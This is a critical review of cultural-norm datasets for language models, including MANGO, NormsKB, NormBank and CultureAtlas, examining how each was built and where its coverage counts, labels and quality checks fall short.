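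However, outsiders may write down things that local people consider too obvious to mention, as the discussion of reporting bias in GeoMLAMA suggested. Tonga and colleagues criticise the dominance of English in cultural knowledge bases, but their own results partly favour it. English had an even larger advantage for Egypt than for China. Evaluators judged 57 per cent of GPT-4o's English statements about Egypt culturally relevant, compared with only 13 per cent of the Arabic ones. For Indonesia, the local language was slightly ahead, with 42 per cent against 40. These statements came from a model that probably learned from far more English than Arabic, so they are only indirect evidence about web pages. Pages in local languages would probably add customs that CANDLE lacks, but replacing the English pages with them could lose others.

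### MANGO: 11,000 cultures from GPT-3.5

In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to generate assertions instead of extracting them from web pages. Their collection, MANGO, contains 167,000 of them. They started with CANDLE's 272 places and 14 religions, but not its occupations, and a long list of everyday concepts such as chopsticks. For each concept, GPT-3.5 named cultures with different customs. This added 10,510 cultures, which they used as prompts in a second round.

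This removes the restriction to a fixed list, and ethnic groups now appear as subjects. But a model produced the 11,000 "culture" labels, and they overlap. For example, "Western countries" and the United States are separate labels, with 5,788 and 9,097 assertions. The Māori have 73, and the average is about 15. Nguyen concedes that size is "only a crude proxy for coverage", since a collection could have many cultures with a single assertion each.

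MANGO also retains CANDLE's bias toward differences between cultures. The example assertions in its prompts come in contrasting pairs, such as rice as a staple food in East Asia and a side dish in Europe, which steers GPT-3.5 toward contrasts. Unlike CANDLE's assertions, which can be traced to web pages, GPT-3.5's assertions about groups such as the Māori cannot be traced to a source.

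## NormsKB: norms extracted from television and chat conversations

GPT-3 wrote the norms in NormsKB from conversations, whereas GPT-3.5 later wrote the assertions in MANGO without them. Most of the text came from Chinese messages, phone calls and online videos, and most of the rest came from English-language television. The choice of conversations therefore largely determined which cultures could appear.

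### From five lines of dialogue to a norm

NormSAGE, the method behind NormsKB, cuts each transcript into pieces of five lines and takes each piece through four steps:

1. *Proposal.* GPT-3 reads the piece and suggests norms that apply to it. It writes them in English even if the conversation is in Chinese.
2. *Correctness.* GPT-3 reads each norm on its own and answers the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" NormSAGE drops the norm if the score is below 0.7.
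3. *Grounding.* GPT-3 decides whether the dialogue entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. NormSAGE drops the norm if the score is below 0.6.
4. *Duplicates.* A language model turns each norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. NormSAGE drops a norm if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

Both scores come from the probabilities that GPT-3 assigns to its possible answers:

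correctness = *p*(yes) ÷ [*p*(yes) + *p*(no)]

grounding = [*p*(entails) + *p*(contradicts)] ÷ [*p*(entails) + *p*(contradicts) + *p*(irrelevant)]

If GPT-3 gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, for example, the correctness score is 0.75 and the norm stays. A contradiction counts as grounding because people also reveal norms by breaking them. In one scene of the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan talks over a manager. This contradicts the norm GPT-3 proposed, that it is important to let others speak.

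Fung and colleagues tested both checks on samples of 100. The correctness check matched human annotators' judgements 81 per cent of the time, and the grounding check correctly distinguished relevant from irrelevant norms 79 per cent of the time. T0pp, a model one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, did slightly better on correctness. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 accepted too many norms because it had generated them itself.

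The wording of the correctness question may also bias answers against unfamiliar customs. A statement about arranged marriage can correctly describe a custom that many people find unacceptable, and it is unclear from the question whether to judge the description or the custom.

Step 4 carries a similar risk. "In India, it is polite to offer guests food" and "In Pakistan, it is polite to offer guests food" differ by one word, so this step could drop the second as a duplicate. *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) used the same threshold for a later collection but compared norms only within each culture, which avoids the problem.

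### The thirteen sources

Fung and colleagues list these sources, with their length in tokens:

| Source | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory*, *Friends*, *How I Met Your Mother*, *Grey's Anatomy*, *Castle* | US series set in California, New York and Seattle | 147,523 |
| *Never Have I Ever* | Indian girl growing up in the United States | 39,847 |
| *Black-ish* | African American family | 33,993 |
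| *Fresh Off the Boat* | Taiwanese family in the United States | 26,056 |
| *Citizen Khan* | Pakistani family in Britain | 22,985 |
| *Outsourced* | American salesman in India | 1,464 |
| Negotiations | US–China talks and purchases from street vendors | 19,487 |
| *American Factory* | documentary about a Chinese company's factory in Ohio | 10,840 |
| Chinese corpus | text messages, phone calls and online videos | 1.2 million |

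About 80 per cent of the 1.5 million tokens come from the Chinese corpus, which the Linguistic Data Consortium released for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The same programme funded NormSAGE, which probably explains the choice of Chinese. No source is about people from Africa, Latin America or the Arab world.

*Outsourced*, an American romantic comedy from 2006, is the only source set in India. The film runs for 103 minutes, but its 1,464 tokens of text amount to only 123 turns of dialogue, or about 25 five-line pieces. *Never Have I Ever* has 27 times as much text, but it shows an Indian family in the United States.

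Where Wikipedia has a summary of the show or film, GPT-3 uses it to label each person's culture at the country or state level. For *Outsourced*, it labelled Todd, the salesman from Seattle, as American and Puro, the man he trains, as Indian. NormSAGE then adds these labels to the prompt for step 1.

A label of this kind doesn't fit a family with two cultures well. GPT-3 used *Citizen Khan*, a show set in Birmingham, to derive the norm that a bride and groom in Pakistani culture may not meet until their wedding day. NormsKB therefore bases a norm about Pakistan on a fictional family in England. Such a family may have kept customs that people in Lahore have given up, or the reverse.

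### Fiction as a source of norms

Fung and colleagues used television because real conversations are private and seldom show anything interesting about norms. Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for it in *VideoNorms*, citing an argument from sociological research that scripted television strongly reflects what people expect of one another in real life. They also point out that characters in comedies often break norms for laughs.

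This argument works best when a show's writers and viewers share the culture on screen. A joke about a rude guest in a Chinese sitcom depends on Chinese viewers knowing the rule. Much of the comedy in *Outsourced* depends on American viewers finding India strange, so its picture of India resembles the travellers' descriptions in CANDLE. The other shows vary. *Fresh Off the Boat* is based on the autobiography of Eddie Huang, who grew up in a family like the one it portrays, but an American network made it for a general audience.

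Fiction made for local viewers was available, at least for China. Varimalla and colleagues used four Chinese series and four American ones. Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, generated about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations from some 23,000 Chinese conversations. More than two-thirds of these conversations came from Chinese television, and the rest came from forums and chats in the DARPA programme.

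Automatic extraction from local fiction can still be unreliable. In VideoNorms, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed the norms and three people from the culture corrected each one. They changed 18 to 26 per cent of the entries for the American series and 42 to 53 per cent for the Chinese ones. Some of this difference may reflect disagreement among the annotators, because all three agreed on 54 per cent of the American items but only 14 per cent of the Chinese ones. Still, NormSAGE relied on GPT-3, a much older model than Gemini 2.0 Pro, to check its own work.

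In *MINDS*, Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) used real speech instead of fiction. They recorded 31 conversations in which one person spoke Mandarin or Spanish and the other answered in English. Annotators labelled individual turns with a norm category, such as thanks or criticism, and recorded whether the speaker followed or broke the norm. Sahu and colleagues note that NormsKB lacks such labels. Using real speech kept the dataset small, with 12 Mandarin speakers and 22 Spanish speakers. The dataset also groups people by language, so it does not distinguish Spanish speakers from different countries, such as Mexico and Spain.

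### 1,250 culture-specific norms out of 20,500

NormsKB contains about 20,500 norms, of which Fung and colleagues count 1,250 (6 per cent) as culture-specific. Their examples of these name a culture. One is that hosts in India should always offer guests food and drink, even if the guests decline. Most of the rest are presumably more like the norm that lewd comments are impolite, which GPT-3 derived from a police interview in *Castle* and which would hold in many countries.

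The low share may be partly due to how NormSAGE assigns labels, since private text messages, unlike sitcoms, have no Wikipedia summary. The Chinese corpus could therefore supply most of the text and still produce few norms that contain the word "Chinese".

Stories also seem to elicit general norms from both people and GPT-4. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) took 20 film plots each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked GPT-4 and people from each country to write the norms they found in them. Other people from the same country rated the results. GPT-4's norms were about as accurate as the human ones but less specific to the culture. But no average specificity rating was above 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, even for the norms people wrote.

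A collection can easily reach a higher share of labelled norms by naming a culture in every prompt. Pham and colleagues did this with ChatGPT. They objected that NormSAGE needs real dialogue, which may not exist for some cultures, so they replaced the dialogue with a list of circumstances such as the topic, the place and the speakers' ages. This produced 155,929 norms, each assigned to one of six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian or Afghan. But they found that many of the norms were too general, because ChatGPT did not use all the circumstances it had been given. The share of labelled norms therefore depends partly on how the prompts were written, and a label doesn't guarantee that a norm is distinctive.

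Even with a label in every prompt, the number of norms differed between cultures. Pham and colleagues used about 5,000 sets of circumstances for each culture, but obtained 34,213 British norms and only 17,960 Afghan ones. ChatGPT apparently produced more duplicates for Afghanistan, or rejected more of its own outputs when it checked them.

The 1,250 norms are the part of NormsKB that is useful for testing knowledge of particular cultures. Spread evenly over five countries, they would come to 250 each, less than a tenth of CANDLE's average.

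### Guessing which culture a norm belongs to

To check whether the culture-specific norms are right, Fung and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of norms from different cultures that contradict each other. In one pair, a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet before their wedding day, while a British couple normally do. For each comparison of two cultures, they picked ten pairs at random, hid the cultures' names, and asked people familiar with both cultures to decide which norm belonged to which.

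| Cultures compared | Source | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Muslim | *Citizen Khan* | 91% |
| American and Indian | *Outsourced* | 82% |
| American and Taiwanese | *Fresh Off the Boat* | 74% |
| African American and Caucasian American | *Black-ish* | 73% |
| Average | | 80% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The annotators agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 60.8 per cent.

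The average is well above chance, even though it rests on only 40 pairs. Its standard error is about six points if annotators tend to be right or wrong together on a pair. The differences between the rows are much less reliable, because a figure based on ten pairs has a standard error of roughly 13 points. The gap between 91 per cent for Muslims and 73 per cent for African Americans is therefore not good evidence that the norms about Muslims are better.

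As in the country-guessing test for CANDLE, stereotypes could raise the score. Choosing pairs that contradict each other probably makes this worse, because it favours sharp contrasts. Fung and colleagues warn that people might regard some of the norms as stereotypical. The test also includes no comparison with China, although the Chinese corpus is by far the largest source.

### Cantonese, Chinese and the published counts

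The labels in the test mix religious groups ("Muslim"), groups of countries ("Western") and ethnic groups within one country ("African American"). Fung and colleagues do not separate levels such as Cantonese and Chinese, so they rely on the cultural references in the source. A custom from Guangdong is therefore labelled Cantonese if the text calls it that, and otherwise Chinese or not at all.

This makes it hard to tell what the published counts for NormsKB refer to, such as the five countries and ten ethnolinguistic groups in Fung and colleagues' comparison for CultureAtlas. The five countries are probably the United States, the United Kingdom, China, India and Pakistan. Taiwan would be a sixth, but it is not a member of the United Nations. Some of the states and cities in the comparison may be the settings of the shows.

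The "no" for a multilingual data source is especially odd because four-fifths of the raw text is Chinese. The finished norms are all in English, but that doesn't explain the "no", since CultureAtlas's are too and it gets a "yes".

Outside researchers had trouble checking any of this. The NormSAGE paper offers the data to users who sign an agreement, but *Scalable Frame-based Construction of Sociocultural NormBases for Socially-Aware Dialogues* (2024) reports that the dataset had not been released at the time of that study. The study instead reran the method on other Chinese dialogues, using GPT-3.5. University students from China rated the correctness of the norms at about 3.9 out of 5, compared with the 4.6 that Fung and colleagues had reported for norms from Chinese conversations. The lower score is only indirect evidence about NormsKB, because the dialogues and the model were different.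 When the prompt also described the social situation, such as its formality and the speakers' relationship, the students' ratings rose to between 4.1 and 4.3.

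## NormBank: norms for 160 countries written by annotators in the United States

For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues had annotators start from a behaviour in a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and describe the circumstances in which it would be expected, acceptable or surprising. This reversed the procedure behind NormsKB, in which GPT-3 looked for norms in conversations. A norm includes a country only if an annotator chose to add one, so NormBank covers many situations but probably has little on most of its 160 countries.

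### How a constraint reverses a label

Every norm has a setting, a behaviour, a label and one or more constraints, which are the conditions under which the label holds. "Expected" means that duty requires the behaviour or that it is very likely. "Okay" means permitted or fairly likely, and "unexpected" means forbidden, stigmatised or very unlikely. Ziems and colleagues illustrate this with drinking coffee:

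| Setting | Constraints | Label for drinking coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Café | the person is a customer | expected |
| Café | the person is a barista at work | unexpected |
| Classroom | the person is a student and a child | unexpected |

Ziems and colleagues call such norms non-monotonic, meaning that additional information can cancel a conclusion. A combination of constraints can also have a different label from each constraint alone. For example, it is usually okay to drink soda while working, and usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to do so while working.

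However, the labels mix rules with probabilities. According to one norm, it is unexpected for a bookkeeper to fix a broken appliance in a garage. That may be unusual, but it breaks no rule, even though the released data label unexpected behavior "taboo".

The constraints follow a taxonomy called SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette). It borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a performance on a stage. Its main parts are:

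- *Settings*: 129 places, such as a bus or a hospital, from a general knowledge base and a collection of film scenes.
- *Environment*: 404 constraints, including the weather, the time of day, holidays and the country.
- *Roles*: 928 roles, such as customer or dentist, most of them suggested by GPT-3.
- *Attributes*: 578 constraints on the person, including age, gender, religion, ethnicity, diet and medical conditions.
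- *Behaviours*: what people do, again largely suggested by GPT-3.

NormBank has 155,423 norms with 408,407 constraints, an average of 2.63 per norm. Ziems and colleagues call a combination of constraints a situation, and count 70,215 different situations.

Fung and colleagues class NormBank with resources drawn from language models, and warn that such resources can contain only what a model has learned. The warning applies to NormBank's behaviours, which GPT-3 generated, but not to its constraints and labels, which came from people. Annotators were given each behaviour, so a custom could become the subject of a norm only if GPT-3 had proposed it. For example, annotators could select Lunar New Year from the holiday menu, but they could write a norm about giving red envelopes only if GPT-3 had proposed that behaviour for some setting.

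### Where the 160 countries come from

Annotators pick a country from a menu of 195 to show where the scene takes place, and this country stands in for regional culture. They would need to give an ethnicity instead for a wedding of two Cambodians in California, and to type in a region for a custom of Guangdong.

The country is optional, and most norms don't specify one. Ziems and colleagues report that about 40,000 norms, or 24 per cent, use at least one of eight identity attributes: country, age, education, gender, race or ethnicity, religion, sexuality and social class. The share that specifies a country must be smaller still. The 24 per cent is based on a total of 169,000 norms, not the published 155,423.

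The first 100 rows of the released data, which appear to be in random order, give a rough idea of how much rarer:

| Attribute | Norms out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Age | 16 |
| Gender | 9 |
| Country | 8 |
| Religion | 6 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0 |
| Any of the eight attributes | 28 |

If 8 per cent is typical, about 12,000 norms name a country. That is an average of fewer than 80 for each of the 160 countries, compared with about 2,700 assertions per country in CANDLE. Because the 8 per cent comes from a sample of 100, the true average could be from about 40 to 150, and the norms are unlikely to be spread evenly. NormBank's test portion of 15,495 norms would have about eight per country, which is too few to score a model's knowledge of any one country.

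The 160 in Fung and colleagues' comparison is probably a count of the countries mentioned, which would then be the ones annotators happened to choose or type.

The comparison's other counts for NormBank are harder to explain. NormBank's menus can hardly contain the 551 ethnolinguistic groups counted, because its taxonomy has only 578 attribute constraints, and these include ages, diets and adjectives such as "dizzy". Some of the groups presumably come from text that annotators typed, or from nationalities that are also the names of languages. Others may be accidental matches with ordinary words, since ISO 639-3 includes languages called Bench, Day and Even. The 102 states and 493 cities may also come from typed text or accidental matches, because SCENE has no menu for either and a search for place names could mistake the word "bath" for the English city.

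Mention counts can also overstate coverage of the 30 religions. Four of the six sampled norms that mention a religion apply only to people who do not follow it. In one, a discus thrower is expected to use leather equipment if the person is neither vegan nor Jain. This would count as coverage of Jainism, although the norm only implies that Jains might avoid leather.

### What American annotators wrote about other countries

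Ziems and colleagues recruited the annotators, all English speakers in the United States, on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2022. Workers needed a record of at least 100 tasks with 98 per cent accepted, and had to pass a six-question test. They then completed trial tasks and received 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each. Median pay was $30 an hour. The researchers audited 250 annotations on three occasions.

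These checks tested effort and logic rather than knowledge of other countries. One question in the entry test includes the doubtful claim that Hinduism and Judaism both forbid shellfish. The correct answer is that a person may eat shrimp in a restaurant only if they belong to neither religion. Many Hindus in Bengal and Kerala eat prawns, so a worker from Kolkata would have had to ignore what people eat at home to answer correctly.

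These are the eight sampled norms that name a country:

| Country | Behaviour and setting | Main other constraints | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | drink alcohol at a pool | under 21 | unexpected |
| United States | kiss someone on a running track | young man, not Muslim, Pride Month | okay |
| United Kingdom | accept gifts from lobbyists in a government office | civil servant | unexpected |
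| United Kingdom | drink alcohol in a bedroom | not a child, not pregnant, not Muslim or Jain | okay |
| Germany | kiss someone in an art gallery | senior citizen, not Muslim | okay |
| Japan | sit on the floor of a basement | renter having a candlelit dinner | expected |
| Iran | wear revealing clothes in a barber shop or beauty salon | woman | unexpected |
| China | get a tattoo of a communist symbol | not a teenager or adult, before March 2022 | unexpected |

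Several of these would probably have the same label in many other countries. Civil servants in most places are not supposed to take gifts from lobbyists, for example. Workers may have made such additions partly because they earned an extra 18 cents for each additional constraint. This bonus encouraged detail, as Ziems and colleagues intended, but also rewarded padding. One norm allows a walk on a country road if the walker is not naked and has none of nine medical conditions, including malaria and Ebola.

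The label for the norm about Iran is probably wrong for a women's beauty salon. Iranian law restricts what women wear in public, but women's salons there are closed to men, and customers take off their headscarves inside. An annotator who had been to one would be more likely to notice this than someone who knew the dress code only from the news.

Eight norms are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Some annotators may also have grown up in the countries they described. Ziems and colleagues surveyed the annotators' political leanings and moral values and released the results with the data. They do not report where the annotators grew up, so NormBank's users can't tell first-hand accounts from guesses.

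### The Cambodian New Year and the quality checks

Ziems and colleagues also asked people to evaluate a sample of the finished norms. Two of the questions concerned whole situations, and the other two concerned individual constraints:

| Question | Share judged positively |
|---|---|
| Can all the constraints be true at once? | 82.5% of situations |
| Does the situation make the label accurate? | 55.0% of situations |
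| Does the constraint help to express a rule or expectation? | 72.9% of constraints |
| Is the constraint relevant and not redundant? | 81.7% of constraints |

The 55 per cent is the most important figure for anyone who wants to use NormBank as an answer key. It is low, but Ziems and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements reflect differences in annotators' experience and outlook. In their example, one annotator, who probably knew the ceremony of Pithi Srang Preah, marked honouring one's ancestors at the Cambodian New Year as normal. Another, who did not know the ceremony, marked it as unexpected.

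One annotator knew the custom and the other did not, so this is not really a difference of outlook. The evaluators decided correctness by majority vote, which makes the effect of such gaps in knowledge worse. If one evaluator in ten knows a custom and three vote, the chance that at least two know it is less than 3 per cent. If the others reject what they don't recognise, a correct norm will nearly always fail, while a common stereotype may pass. The 55 per cent could therefore be too low for unfamiliar customs and too high for familiar misconceptions.

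Ziems and colleagues' results for language models suggest a related problem. They hid some of the labels and trained RoBERTa, a small model, on the rest of NormBank. It correctly predicted 75.4 per cent of the hidden labels, well above the share of situations that evaluators judged correct. The two figures measure different things, but RoBERTa may have partly learned how these annotators tended to answer.

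### Does the situation matter more than the country?

There is a good argument for NormBank's focus on setting and role, which often predict more about what is appropriate than nationality alone does. A barista who sits down with a coffee during the morning rush would annoy colleagues in Lagos as well as in Seattle, and much of everyday life is like this. Ziems and colleagues also didn't set out to catalogue national customs, and Fung and colleagues counted the countries only later.

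However, the small number of norms with a country is weak evidence that countries seldom matter. People notice that a rule is local when they have seen it done differently elsewhere, and otherwise they have no reason to add a country. Under one of the 100 sampled norms, a student over 21 may have alcohol in a campus apartment. The constraints don't include a country, so the norm looks universal, but it is about the United States, where the drinking age is 21. Most countries set a lower age.

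In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether language models treat local norms as universal, an error they call "scope inflation". Of the 3,323 norms in their dataset, 975 are universal, such as the prohibition of torture, and 2,348 belong to one of 49 countries. Researchers with native-level familiarity reviewed the country norms, and a norm stayed in the dataset only if at least two of three reviewers confirmed its scope. The dataset averages 48 country norms per country, within the range estimated above for NormBank, although NormBank is nearly 50 times larger.

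When Liang and colleagues asked 21 models about one country at a time, the models linked up to 33 per cent of the local norms to at least one wrong country. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right. ScopeBench's example of a local norm is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, which people in Japan also observe. Reviewers who know one country well can confirm that a custom exists there, but not necessarily where else it exists.

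Country and situation are not always enough to specify a norm. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 77 countries and territories, separates national taboos from those of a religion, region or ethnic group. One of its examples is the Tu people in China, who do not eat horses, mules or donkeys. SCENE could express this rule with an ethnicity constraint, but an annotator in the United States would have to know the rule. Datasets whose questions come from residents of the places they describe, such as BLEnD, CulturalBench and INCLUDE, are more likely to include such customs.

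Norms also change, and NormBank records what its annotators thought in 2022. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) found both change over time and variation between cultures in everyday behaviour, where the argument that situation matters more than country should be strongest. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how quickly NormBank will become unreliable.

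Current models may need testing least on purely situational norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with people on 555 everyday scenarios, and the models predicted the average judgement of appropriateness better than nearly every individual did. They still made systematic errors, and different models tended to make the same ones. The average judgement depends on who took part, so a model can do very well on such a test without being able to predict how the answers would differ in Cambodia.

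## CultureAtlas: Wikipedia statements tagged with 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups

Annotators in the United States chose which countries to write about for NormBank. Fung and colleagues instead built CultureAtlas from Wikipedia statements, using a language model to label each one with the country, region, people or religion it concerned. This let them include far more places than any team of annotators could know. However, the accuracy of the published counts depends on the labels, and Fung and colleagues do not report how often those were correct.

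### From 41,000 pages to 21,000 tagged sentences

Fung and colleagues started from countries, not from peoples or regions. For each country, they looked for Wikipedia pages on topics such as holidays, dining etiquette, marriage, education and honorifics. They then followed links up to two steps away, for example from a page on Chinese holidays to one on the Chinese New Year, and then to one on red envelopes. They also took the version of each page in the culture's main language and translated it into English.

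Three steps turned the pages into statements:

1. *Filtering.* A classifier labels each sentence as a general assertion or a specific fact. It keeps about 52 per cent of them and drops, for example, a sentence about Chinese universities in a 2020 ranking.
2. *Rewriting.* Each statement has to make sense on its own, so this step replaces unclear pronouns and adds missing information from earlier in the paragraph.
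3. *Tagging.* A language model answers questions such as "Which country is mentioned or implied in the sentence?" Similar questions cover the region, ethnic group, ethnolinguistic subgroup, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation.

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 41,000 |
| Sentences on those pages | 907,000 |
| General statements about culture | 127,000 |
| Tagged statements relevant to breaking a norm | 21,000 |
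| Test set | 10,000 |

If the filter keeps 52 per cent of 907,000 sentences, about 470,000 should remain, so something else must have removed another 345,000. They were probably removed by a further question that has the model sort sentences into norms, beliefs or rituals, history, politics and facts.

Some of the surviving statements aren't norms. One published example is that Shanghainese pronouns do not distinguish gender, and another is about the political consensus on language policy in Catalonia. Fung and colleagues define culture broadly, including linguistic form as well as values and shared knowledge. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) credits CultureAtlas with broadening the field, but criticises culture benchmarks in general for defining culture inconsistently and too simply.

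The words "mentioned or implied" in the tagging questions also cause problems. One statement explains that people in Barbados drive on the left, as in the United Kingdom, because Barbados was a British colony. It mentions both countries but is only about Barbados. Implied cultures are harder still to tag because the model has to guess them. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which maps how datasets represent countries, separates explicit from inferred country labels and bases its main analyses on the explicit ones. CultureAtlas's published counts combine mentioned and implied cultures, so readers cannot tell how many of the 2,557 groups appear by name.

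A tag also doesn't show that a custom is distinctive. More than 70 countries and territories drive on the left, but the statement about Barbados counts towards Barbados as much as a custom found only there. *Conceptual Cultural Index* points out that CultureAtlas, like CANDLE and MANGO, has no score for how specific each sentence is to its culture.

### False statements from a language model

To produce the false statements that a true-or-false test also needs, Fung and colleagues gave a language model a true statement and the instruction "Based on this topic, come up with norms that are not true". They then had GPT-4 remove any result it classified as absurd or very hard to believe. Finally, a program retrieved related text from the web and checked that none of it entailed the generated statement.

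The web check can catch a "false" statement that is actually true only if someone has described the custom online. A real custom from a little-documented region could therefore remain labeled false, so the check is weakest for the places that CultureAtlas was meant to add.

It can fail for well-documented places too. One of the statements published as false is that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney. In Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, many people do this with *pachadi*, a type of chutney. A model that relied on this fact would lose a point for calling the statement true. Another statement published as false gives "Khabar" as a common Malay greeting, when the usual greeting is "Apa khabar". This tests whether a model can detect a missing word more than whether it has learned how Malays greet each other.

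The true and false statements also differ in style. The true ones come from Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. Several of the false ones sound machine-written, such as the claim that people in Bhutan wear robes woven with threads blessed by monks. A model could use such clues, rather than facts about Bhutan, to get the right answer. Fung and colleagues don't report a test that would rule this out.

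### Ten samples and five judges

To check data quality, Fung and colleagues took ten random statements from each processing step and asked five judges whether those labeled true were correct and those labeled false were incorrect.

| Statements | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| True, original sentence | 49.5% |
| True, after processing | 93.2% |
| False, as first generated | 81.1% |
| False, after GPT-4's check | 90.1% |
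| False, after GPT-4's check and the web check | 92.0% |

The judges also rejected original sentences that had unclear pronouns or contained nothing specific to a culture. Processing could fix many of these, so the low rate for the original sentences does not mean that half of Wikipedia is wrong.

Ten statements per step is a very small sample. Even if only 80 per cent of the statements were good, a sample of ten would contain at least nine good ones more than a third of the time. The 1.9-point difference between the last two rows is therefore no evidence that the web check helps. The description of the procedure is also incomplete or inaccurate. Five judges rating ten statements would make 50 judgements, so every pass rate would be a multiple of 2 per cent, but only one of the five rates is.

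The judges knew cultures in only four countries. If the samples came from the whole collection, most were probably about places the judges did not know, and if they came only from the judges' own countries, the results don't apply to other countries. The judges also checked only whether the statements were true, not whether the model had tagged the right region or people.

### Regional statements by country

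In an appendix, Fung and colleagues list the pages and sentences about regions within each country. These are some of the figures:

| Country | Pages | Region-specific sentences |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,452 | 42,400 |
| India | 847 | 18,400 |
| Italy | 560 | 8,500 |
| China | 409 | 8,100 |
| United Kingdom | 229 | 7,200 |
| Argentina | 222 | 1,400 |
| Bhutan | 53 | 300 |
| Iran | 22 | 100 |
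| Guatemala, Haiti, Syria | 0 | 0 |

The list contains only 107 countries, and Egypt, France, Mexico, Nigeria and Russia are among those missing. One column stops at China, the next runs from Georgia to Lithuania, and the last runs backwards from Zimbabwe to the Solomon Islands. This looks like a layout error, particularly as Afghanistan appears twice.

The United States has more than a quarter of the sentences in the printed rows. The 27 African countries in the list have about 7,500 between them, roughly as many as the United Kingdom alone. Population doesn't explain the pattern, since Iran has around a hundred times as many people as Bhutan but fewer sentences.

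Fourteen countries, including Iceland, Jamaica and Kuwait, have no pages in this list. The dataset may still have statements about each of these countries as a whole, so the zeros don't contradict the published count of 193 countries. The page search or the tagging probably failed for some of them, since Wikipedia has long articles on the cultures of Iceland and Jamaica. Kuwait has no pages even though one of the published test statements is about Kuwait City.

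The totals are also puzzling, because the printed rows add up to about 149,000 sentences, more than the 127,000 general statements in the whole collection. Some of the excess may come from sentences counted for several countries, but the list probably consists largely of unfiltered sentences. Its rows have about 17 sentences per page, and the whole collection had 22 per page before filtering and only 3 afterwards. If American sentences survived the filters at the average rate, only about 6,000 of the 42,400 would remain.

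### Hittite, Esperanto and Notre

CultureAtlas's figure of 2,557 is the number of ethnolinguistic groups mentioned in the collection. A group could enter only through a page about a country or a page linked from one, because Fung and colleagues did not search for pages on each group. Two links can lead far from present-day customs, such as from Turkish culture through the history of Anatolia to the Hittites.

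The appendix lists 189 of the groups with one number each, but it is unclear whether the number counts pages or sentences. The Hittites have 70, the Etruscans 69 and the Mycenaean Greeks 62, all more than the 58 for the Javanese, a group of around 100 million people. The Kurds have 11. The three ancient peoples no longer exist, so including them raises the number of groups without improving a test of present-day manners. Some peoples still exist after their language has died out, though. The Chitimacha still live in Louisiana, although their language has no native speakers left.

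Several other entries are not peoples in the ordinary sense. Esperanto has 36 statements, "Germanic" and "Batak languages" are language families, which ISO 639-3 does not list, and "Cuban" is a nationality. Fung and colleagues also state that the collection contains all 56 of China's official ethnic groups, including the Hui, who have no language code of their own. The count must therefore combine the ISO list with names from other sources. A language family can also overlap with its members, so one statement about a Batak people might count towards two groups.

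As with NormBank, some of the language names are also ordinary words:

| Name in the list | Number | Where people speak or spoke the language | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre | 112 | Benin | "our" in French, as in Notre-Dame |
| Con | 48 | Laos | "with" in Spanish, as in *chili con carne* |
| Reel | 24 | South Sudan | a Scottish and Irish dance |
| Bora | 17 | Peru and Colombia | an Aboriginal Australian initiation ceremony |
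| Hermit | 11 | Papua New Guinea | a religious recluse |
| Sari | 10 | Cameroon | a South Asian garment |

All six names have entries in ISO 639-3, so none is wrong in itself. The numbers appear to include false matches, but this is an inference, because Fung and colleagues do not explain how they linked sentences to language names. The evidence is strongest for Notre. ASJP, a database of word lists from the world's languages, gives it 1,500 speakers, and Wikipedia has only a few lines about it, yet its number is almost twice that of Javanese. A language model is unlikely to answer "Notre" when asked which people a sentence about Notre-Dame in Paris concerns. A simple search for language names in the sentences or the model's answers could easily produce this result.

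False matches probably don't account for most of the 2,557 groups. Of the 189 printed names, only these six and perhaps a few others look suspicious. Even if one name in ten had only false matches, about 2,300 groups would remain. However, the printed names seem to be a sample, since they leave out peoples as large as the Han, the Bengalis and the Yoruba, and the share of suspicious names could be higher or lower in the rest of the list.

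### Scores by resource tier in 2024

Fung and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, so the scores matter only for what they show about the test. They divided countries into three tiers by economic development, on the reasoning that richer societies produce more text for models to learn from. Their examples are:

- *High-resource*: the United States, China, France, Spain and Japan.
- *Mid-resource*: Türkiye, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia and Argentina.
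- *Low-resource*: Laos, Bhutan, Congo and Serbia.

The scores combine precision (the share of statements called true that are true) and recall (the share of true statements that the model recognises):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | All | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, chat | 56.1 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, chat-HF | 41.0 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
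| Llama-2 13B, chat | 69.7 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 29.6 |
| Llama-2 13B, chat-HF | 32.7 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
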